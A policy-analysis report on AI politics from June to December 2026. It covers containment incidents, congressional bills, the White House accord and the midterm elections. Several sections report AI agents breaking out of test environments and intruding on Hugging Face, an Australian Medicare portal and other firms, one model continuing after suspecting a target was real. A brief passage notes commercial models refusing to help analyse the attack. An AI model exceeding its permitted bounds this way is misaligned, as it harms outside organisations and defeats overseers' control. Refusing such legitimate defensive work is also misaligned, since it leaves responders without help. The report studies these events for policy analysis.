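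Some of the advertisements against Bores dealt with his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. This makes sense because polls show that three-quarters of voters want more AI regulation, so a group that wants light regulation has little to gain by reminding them of the subject. Low salience also reduces the amount the group needs to spend. In the imaginary district, the supporter of regulation had a lead of 500 votes from people who cared most about AI, and an advertisement on any subject could erase it by persuading 250 voters to switch sides.

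On the other side, two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates of both parties who favoured safeguards. It opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws without putting strong rules in their place. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, which exposed the group to the familiar complaint that a company was paying for rules that suited it. One of the first politicians it supported was Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican known for her work on children's online safety. She had led the successful effort to remove the provision against state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill.

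Both sides were also trying to influence legislators who were not on the ballot. If a well-funded campaign defeats the sponsor of one AI law, other legislators may decide not to sponsor the next one, which would be another case of nondecision-making.

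## June to October 2026: AI incidents, insiders' warnings and the political response

Before July 2026, people who wanted rules on loss of control over AI could cite little evidence from outside the AI companies' own laboratories. By October, four leading developers had admitted that AI agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission during testing. These admissions led to several bills in Congress, a parliamentary hearing in Australia and a voluntary agreement at the White House.

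### The attack on Hugging Face

Over the weekend of 11 July, an intruder got into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets for other developers. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but did not know whose system it was. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

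OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to its later technical report. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The models had been taking a test of hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off. They left the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers, although nobody had asked them to attack a real company.

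On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the Hugging Face breach, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). This limit matters because the public has only OpenAI's own account of the preceding weeks, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

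### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found three intrusions by the next day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

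Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Google did not confirm until 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026) reports that it did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. An outside contractor, Irregular, had run the tests for all three developers. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular had notified them in late July.

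The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all came from the same mistake, a test environment that was connected to the internet when it should not have been. They are therefore closer to one containment failure than to three, but they give separate evidence of how different models behave online. Google said Gemini stopped each time it recognised that a company was real, whereas Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued after suspecting that a company was real.

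Google used this difference to defend its silence. It said no harm had resulted and compared the episode to a "bug bounty", in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Jack Cable, who runs a security start-up, answered that models were leaving their permitted bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks. In the terms of Dillon's near-miss research, Google treated the event as a resilient near miss, while Cable treated it as a vulnerable one.

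| Developer and those affected | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Meta, one company | Not disclosed | Late July | 5 August |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 18 September |
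| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September |

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tips from the public. The agency read the email the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.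 By then a minister's staff were worried that OpenAI might publish first, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask the company not to publish without agreement.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, 14 weeks after it happened, and set up a taskforce. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The breach still dominated Australian headlines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) attributes this partly to Medicare being a prized and trusted institution.

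On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI. He agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a duty to report such incidents, which the government was considering.

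This was an easy problem for a government to take up because the security of a government website was clearly government's business and a reporting duty was a simple remedy. But the duty would address only the delay. Officials would not learn from it how to keep a more capable agent under control, and developers can report only the incidents they find.

### Whether the July attack was a focusing event

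Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that causes or could cause concentrated harm, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. The attack on Hugging Face was sudden. It also seemed rare, and OpenAI called it unprecedented. But later disclosures showed that AI agents had entered other organisations' systems in April, May and June, on a smaller scale. The July attack became the first known case largely because Hugging Face noticed it.

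The attack did little harm, so its political significance depended on what people thought it revealed. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked whether it might be a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 American reactor accident. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for developers, told them the attack should lead people to take loss of control seriously. Other specialists blamed OpenAI's engineering. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), the security expert Dan Guido called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

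The two readings are more compatible than they sound. If OpenAI was careless, the attack is weaker evidence of how powerful its models are, but it also gives no reason to expect the company to contain stronger ones. But people who see a machine that escaped may want limits on what companies build, while those who see a badly run laboratory may want inspections.

The attack was concentrated on one company, Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not ask for regulation. He thanked OpenAI, called the attack's autonomy "quite mind-blowing", and complained that commercial models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack, which forced them to use a Chinese model. No injured group had a reason to keep the subject before Congress, whereas an oil spill leaves fishing towns that press for compensation for years.

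Officials and the public learned of the attack at the same time, on 16 July, and of OpenAI's role five days later. OpenAI had only about a day to prepare its explanation. Google had about seven weeks, so its case does not meet this part of Birkland's definition, and neither does the Medicare breach. The July attack meets the whole definition, but only weakly, because experts disagreed about the greater harm it revealed.

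### A resignation and an essay

Insiders offered interpretations from the start. A week after OpenAI's admission, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune (2026) that people in the industry had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists still did not know how to prevent one. Employees of AI companies also published a letter of warning in July.

Early in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". His posts spread widely. NDTV reported that he had left before his equity in the company vested, so he gave up money to say this. That made his warning harder to dismiss as self-interest than one from a chief executive, though his forecast was no easier to check.

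On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him.

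The essay went further than the statement on extinction that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had signed in 2023, because it made proposals that could harm their companies' interests. Agreement on a slower pace in general still left open who would slow down first, and by how much.

### What the bills would do

Some members of Congress reacted to the July attack at once. On 22 July, the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) described renewed calls for regulation. The same day, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican, argued that the attack showed why the American testing centre needed proper resources, according to *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body* (Whitford, 2026). The first two bills in the table followed on 23 July.

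| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat | Audits of developers; licensed assessors; power to suspend development in an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican | Ability to shut down or suspend a system; reports of safety incidents | Introduced 23 July |
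| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican | Federal guidelines for identifying and monitoring AI agents | Announced 9 September |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat | Permanent ban; temporary pause on advanced AI; a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Announced 3 September, unveiled 23 September |
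| Revised Senate safety bill | Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune | Testing of models with government experts, aimed at nuclear and biological threats | In negotiation in September |

The Frontier Act would create a senior post in the Commerce Department to license the independent organisations that assess developers. It would also let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development in an emergency, which no statute had specifically authorised a federal official to do. Its sponsors revised the bill later in the year.

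The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, for models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, nearly seven times the largest single fine under New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI presented the attack as the result of a machine that was too powerful, and Klonick objects that this is the problem a kill switch solves. She argues that the attack revealed ordinary corporate failings, and that Congress should require incident reports and independent audits of test environments, and make companies liable for harm to outsiders.

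She is right about the switch, because someone has to know that a system is misbehaving before they can turn it off. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI had identified its agents as the cause. But by her description, the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, which could have shortened the silence over the Google and Medicare cases, depending on how the law defined an incident.

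The bill from Sanders and Casar was the most radical. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, it would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt development of the most advanced systems until the new department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

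Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The bill's central definition would be hard to apply, because a model may surpass people at mathematics but fail at tasks a child can do. Officials would also struggle to show in advance that a system was capable of destroying humanity. The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, but it set out a position for progressive Democrats before the 2026 and 2028 elections.

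### Why the surge came in September

On 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, members of Congress made a burst of proposals. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes dozens of legislators promoting plans. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

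All the basic facts had been public since July, so the delay needs explaining. One explanation, for which there is fairly direct evidence, is that politicians needed an insider to tell them what the attack meant. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the Senate negotiations, who told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by the *Journal*, said that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time.

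That explanation is incomplete, because Toner, Hobbhahn and others had offered similar interpretations in July. Unlike theirs, Coxon's warning was short and personal, and it involved a sacrifice on his part. It also came after several more disclosures, so by September an official could see the July attack as part of a series. Coxon's resignation may have pushed the warning signal over Baumgartner and Jones's threshold, but that idea would have fitted equally well if Congress had waited until October.

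The approaching elections on 3 November are another explanation. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) links the later proposals, including a bill from the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, to voter anxiety. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said AI was consistently one of the top issues voters raised with him. That is hard to reconcile with Gallup's June poll, in which hardly anyone named technology as the country's main problem. People who talk to their representative about AI are not a random sample, and Foster had a reason to emphasise their concern because he wanted a select committee on AI.

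No poll shows whether the incidents changed public opinion, and none of the surveys cited here included the same question about loss of control before and after July. Pew last measured Americans' concern about AI in late June, before the attack, and found it little changed since 2023. A later poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier, but those effects have little to do with agents escaping from tests. In Australia, a JWS Research survey in August, before the Medicare breach became public, found that 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

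The election was 105 days away when OpenAI made its admission and 55 days away on 9 September. An approaching election can make politicians more responsive, but its steady approach does not explain a jump within one week. There was also less time to pass anything, since the House had only the week of 14 September to act before a break that would last until after the election. By announcing a bill at that point, members could show concern without having to negotiate its details.

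The third explanation, that proposals were already drafted, accounts well for the first response. Obernolte and Trahan could introduce a detailed bill two days after OpenAI's admission because they had been working on a draft for months. Klobuchar and Thune had introduced the original version of their bill in 2023, and California's SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement in 2024. But the policy stream, Kingdon's term for the supply of available proposals, was almost as full in July as in September, so ready proposals cannot explain the delay.

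| Explanation | What changed between 21 July and 9 September | What it explains best |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders had to interpret the event | A serving researcher resigned and warned of extinction; more companies disclosed incidents | Why attention jumped in early September |
| Elections were near | The vote came 50 days closer | Why so many members wanted to be seen to act, and why few laws could pass |
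| Proposals were already drafted | Little | What members proposed, and how quickly the first bills appeared |

A fourth possibility is the congressional calendar. Members of Congress normally spend August away from Washington, so a delay of several weeks would have been likely even without the resignation. Outside pressure continued in the meantime. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for an investigation on 31 July. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI in early August to preserve its documents. Some of what looks like sudden interest in Congress was probably members returning to a subject they had left in July.

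Insiders' interpretation still seems the best explanation of the timing, mainly because people close to the Senate bill gave it as their reason. However, they spoke anonymously, and they may have cited a dramatic resignation because it makes a better story for a journalist than a recess. The companies also tried to use the moment. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September that the "AI policy window is open, for now," using Kingdon's term.

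### Whether the companies profited from alarm

Klonick argues that OpenAI turned an embarrassing failure into an advertisement. She uses Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's most extravagant claims and so helps to market its products. OpenAI presented the accidental hacking of a real company as a sign of how capable its models were, rather than as a failure to secure a test environment. It also brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders access to its models. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors' opinion of its technology mattered.

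David Sacks has accused leading laboratories of wanting complicated safety rules that only they could follow, which would protect them from younger competitors. In September he and Cruz shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and have ties to Anthropic staff. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Taylor Budowich, who leads a group supporting President Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism".

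The companies' delays in disclosing breaches are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the marketing claim. If news of a breach were good advertising, Google would not have kept quiet for seven weeks, and OpenAI would not have waited a month to tell Australia. Customers also have reason to be alarmed. Jake Williams, a security researcher, asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. Klonick claims only that OpenAI chose the most flattering description of the attack afterwards, not that it arranged the attack, and the delays do not contradict her claim.

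The strength of Sacks's argument depends on the rule. A large company can afford a yearly audit more easily than a start-up can, so audits may protect large companies from competition. The main federal bills weaken this objection by exempting small developers or scaling their requirements to company size. A pause in development would hurt the largest companies most, although a company in the lead might welcome one that kept its rivals behind. The *Journal* reports that OpenAI and others publicly welcome oversight but have at times warned privately against rules they consider burdensome. Their support for a particular bill that specifies its costs is therefore better evidence of their intentions than an essay or a post.

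The incidents happened whether or not the companies gained from the warnings. Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help, and the Australian government confirmed the flaw in its own portal. But self-interest could distort the step from these incidents to a prediction of catastrophe, and no outside body could verify that prediction.

### From "hoax" to the White House accord

Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September. He wrote that the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world was a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Sacks, by contrast, suspects that the rules would protect the leading companies. On 13 September, the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had said that legislation on AI could not be rushed.

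Within about two weeks, the administration nevertheless made two agreements on AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping at the White House, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The channel gave each government a way to ask about an alarming event before assuming that the other had deliberately caused it. It placed no limit on what either country could build, but it weakened a familiar argument against American rules, that China would never discuss the subject.

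On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

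The accord treated the risks of advanced AI as a proper matter for the president, two weeks after he had called the worst of them a hoax. It gave officials no new power to inspect a model or demand an incident report, so it added much less to state capacity than to legitimacy. It may also have helped close the policy window, because members of Congress who did not want to vote on the Frontier Act could say that the companies had already agreed to outside audits.

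## November and December 2026: the US elections and the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, five weeks after the White House accord. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats also gained six governorships. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, but President Trump's term runs for two more years after that.

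AI was a much bigger campaign subject than in earlier elections. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes similar positions among the Democrats who won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House.

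It is harder to tell how many votes AI changed. CBS News (2026) interprets its exit poll as showing a rejection of Trump, driven partly by frustration with the economy. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey finding that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after allowing for party and ideology. But Trump had promoted data centres, so some voters may have turned against them because they disliked him.

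### What the 56% figure measures

The most quoted evidence comes from an NBC exit poll. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. It quotes the answers but not the full question. Lau and colleagues cite the poll as a sign that voters gave legislators a mandate on AI policy. By contrast, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters.

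The two networks probably used the same interviews, so their results do not confirm each other. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports that one firm, SSRS, polled tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets. The margin of error was only 0.6 percentage points, but a large sample does not resolve the ambiguity of a question that covers two subjects.

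If 56 of every 100 voters give one of the two answers, the published figure is 56%, whatever they have in mind. Perhaps 44 of them are thinking of data centres (electricity bills or a building site nearby), ten of jobs or children, and two of losing control of AI. Or the split could be 20, 16 and 20. Even a question about AI alone would combine the voters thinking of jobs or children with those thinking of losing control.

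The question also let people name as many factors as they liked. About nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) included AI by name in such a list, and 1% of voters chose it first. The exit poll therefore shows widespread concern about AI and data centres but is weak evidence of high salience.

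Other surveys suggest what voters had in mind. When The Conversation's researchers asked people to explain their views on data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs. CBS News found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters tended to oppose data centres. For some people, then, data centres probably stood for AI in general. But the harm they had in mind could have been anything from job losses to a catastrophe.

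There is also little sign that the summer's incidents changed people's minds about the pace of AI. In September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In February, 63% had told Pew it was advancing too quickly, although the pollsters and the wording were different.

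### How many ballot measures passed

Local votes on data centres gave a clearer result, but news reports disagreed about the numbers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), from the election reference site Ballotpedia, counts 41 measures on 3 November. Voters approved 27 that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that supported them. They therefore favoured limits in 40 of the 41 contests, but it would be wrong to say that 40 measures passed.

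The lower figure of 33 was a partial count from Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), taken early on the morning after the election, when several places had reported no votes. Redbud treats a "no" to a data centre as a vote to restrict, so its total also includes data centre proposals that voters rejected. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) set the 33 beside Ballotpedia's total of 41, which could suggest eight losses for the restriction side when there was only one.

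| Figure | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Bonatesta | Measures limiting or opposing data centres that voters approved on 3 November |
| 40 of 41 | Bonatesta | All contests on 3 November in which voters favoured limits |
| 33 of 45 | Redbud Consulting | Restrictive results known early on 4 November |
| 44 of 45 | Redbud Consulting | Restrictive results in its later count |
| 46 of 47 | Bonatesta | Contests in which voters favoured limits, including six held earlier in 2026 |

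Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports the later Redbud count. The two trackers still differ by four measures, probably because they have different rules for what to include. Ballotpedia's 40 of 41 is the best figure for election day, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* confirms that officials had counted the votes on all 41.

Only five of the 27 approved measures were full bans. Twelve were partial bans, some covering only large sites, and three were six-month pauses in Maine. Two in Illinois were advisory. In Ohio, which held about half the contests, WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) predicts that most projects that already have permits will go ahead.

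The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a large data centre was already under construction. Voters there rejected a measure to add an extra review of industrial projects. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, town officials had warned that the measure could cost Harwood tax revenue, and the campaigner behind it said the ballot wording was so unfavourable that "even I would've voted no".

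These results show that residents will use a legal power when they have one. They are weak evidence about the country as a whole, because campaigners tend to seek votes where a project has already caused anger. None of the measures concerned the safety of an AI model.

### Who will handle AI in Congress

Most bills in Congress go to a standing committee, whose chair can schedule a hearing and a vote or take no action on the bill. No single committee is responsible for AI. Before the election, some Democrats had suggested a select committee, which the House can set up for a particular subject, or a joint committee of both chambers.

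Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee. In November, as Lau and colleagues note, Semafor reported that some of the people in line to lead committees opposed the idea because they did not want to lose control of their subjects. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to the incumbent, Chuck Schumer, who had taken no public position.

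Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests that this dispute affects more than members' careers, because moving an issue to a new venue can change how people understand it. Committees call witnesses they already know and prefer remedies they have the authority to write. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, Zoe Lofgren, the likely chair of the House science committee, named quantum technology, fusion and AI as her priorities for legislation. Listed alongside quantum technology and fusion, AI looks like a field of research that needs public support. The House intelligence committee would be more likely to ask what China has obtained.

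The proposed ban on superintelligence is another example. The Standard notes that the House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, while the Senate version went to the commerce committee. The House bill was presumably sent to Oversight because it would create a new federal department. Members of that committee may spend more time on how to organise the government than on whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

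A select committee could examine all these questions together and hear regularly from safety researchers. But House select committees often cannot send bills to the floor, and they expire at the end of a Congress unless members renew them. A single committee would also give companies one obvious place to lobby. When several committees cover AI, advocates who fail with one can try another.

More than 50 advocacy groups therefore concentrated on who would hold the chairs. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* describes their demand for leaders who refuse money from the industry's super PACs, support binding rules and protect stronger state laws. House Democrats' commission on AI had already caused a similar argument. According to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, the commission's five members, including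 Lofgren, had received unusually large support from AI investors, executives and political committees. A donation gives critics a reason to question a member's standing, though it doesn't prove that the member will protect a company.

More than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. A caucus is a voluntary group and cannot issue subpoenas or approve bills. This one plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using its members' contacts to find out what happened and advise Congress. That could be useful, because the public first heard about OpenAI's role in the July attack on Hugging Face from OpenAI itself.

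### The Frontier Act without its Republican sponsor

The Frontier Act began as a bipartisan bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, by the end of November Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

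The change on state laws reverses an earlier compromise. Trahan and Obernolte's first draft limited the states more than most Democrats would accept. Under the new version, federal law would set a minimum, and California or New York could demand more. This would satisfy Democrats who want to protect state laws but deny many companies the uniform national rules they want.

Democrats can pass a bill in the House on their own. In the Senate they would normally need 60 votes to end debate, which means at least four Republicans if all 56 Democrats agree. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. At least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. Losing Obernolte may make the bill easier to pass in the House but harder to turn into law.

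Even if the bill became law, the Trump administration would carry it out. A commerce secretary who thought the risks were exaggerated could choose never to use the emergency powers in the original bill.

### Electricity, jobs and the Nvidia affair

Congress can pay attention to AI without paying attention to catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills on electricity costs, lost jobs, civil rights and cyberattacks, as well as on the safety of frontier models. The proposals on jobs include a fund to retrain workers and a commission on how AI is changing the economy.

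An unrelated scandal drew much of the attention in November. *The New York Times* had reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at an Nvidia customer already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its directors.

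Both parties responded by pressing for tighter limits on chip exports. Congress already had several export bills ready, and its committees on foreign affairs, banking and competition with China could question Huang. In Kingdon's terms, a dramatic problem arose at a favourable moment, when proposals for addressing it already existed. Loss of control over AI had no comparable suspect and no agreed remedy.

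The affair might still help those who want safety rules. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate banking committee, argued that Huang's conduct showed why Congress could not leave technology companies to police themselves. That argument also applies to the voluntary accord. But export limits do not require an American developer to test a model or report an incident. They also draw attention to staying ahead of China, Trump's main reason for resisting domestic rules.

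Democrats' plans for investigations were just as broad. Late November entries in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern Nvidia's chips, Google's treatment of schools and the Department of Homeland Security's use of surveillance technology. Lau and colleagues name AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents as another likely subject.

### What Congress was close to deciding

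By early December catastrophic risk from AI was clearly on the governmental agenda. Members of both parties were drafting bills about it, and Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency. But the risk was not clearly on the decision agenda.

| Matter | Position in early December | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs of data centres | The Senate had voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that includes protection for customers | Decision |
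| Chip exports to China | House leaders of both parties supported adding limits to the annual defence bill | Decision |
| Audits and emergency powers (Frontier Act) | Trahan was revising the bill | Governmental |
| Shutdown requirements and a ban on superintelligence | Sponsors planned to pursue them in the next Congress | Governmental |
| A new committee on AI | Party leaders had not decided | Governmental |

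Any bill that does not become law before the old Congress ends will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The electricity bill had reached the decision agenda but still needed amendments and a final vote, so it might not pass. According to the Associated Press, members had not agreed on which safety proposals to include in a final law or whether federal rules should override state rules.

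Divided government makes investigations the most likely result, because a House or Senate majority can issue subpoenas without the president's consent. It also makes it more likely that modest provisions will be attached to bills Trump needs, as happened with the catastrophic risk act in 2022. A duty to report incidents is a plausible candidate because it appears in several proposals, costs little, and would give officials information they now get only when companies choose to disclose it. A pause in development or a ban on superintelligence is very unlikely while Trump is president.

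Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats might look for common ground with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. Its five aims were protecting children, restraining electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship, and teaching people to use AI. None of these is about losing control of AI, so the easiest deal between Democrats and Trump could leave out catastrophic risk.

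States may act sooner, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments. Nat Purser, who works for a research institute that supports mandatory audits, thought the growing number of state laws would push Congress towards a deal. Companies facing many different rules might accept a federal law, but they would probably ask for one that replaced the state laws.

### Whether the attention will last

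In the third stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, after alarmed discovery, the public realises what a remedy would cost. The debate over data centres was already entering this stage in November. Investors were worried about the votes, and a study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce estimated that data centres would bring the state $40 billion of investment by 2030. The costs of slowing frontier AI would be larger and more widely spread, particularly if share prices fell, but Congress was not yet close enough to a decision for most voters to consider them.

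The two issues could also lose attention for different reasons. Residents may feel they have dealt with data centres once a local limit is in place. Interest in loss of control depends more on new incidents, and people may get used to them if none does serious harm.

If attention to AI risks is fading in 2027, sponsors will reintroduce their bills with fewer supporters, committees will hold hearings without voting, and the next breach by an AI agent will get less coverage than the one at Hugging Face. Pollsters could also help track attention if they asked about data centres, jobs and loss of control separately and repeated the same questions every few months.

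New institutions would be better evidence that attention had lasted, since Peters and Hogwood found that government activity usually stayed higher after public interest had peaked. The clearest sign would be a law giving the federal testing centre permanent duties and more money. Another would be a lasting citizens' organisation, which Peter May thought such policies needed. In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign was modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and had a budget of at least $1 million.
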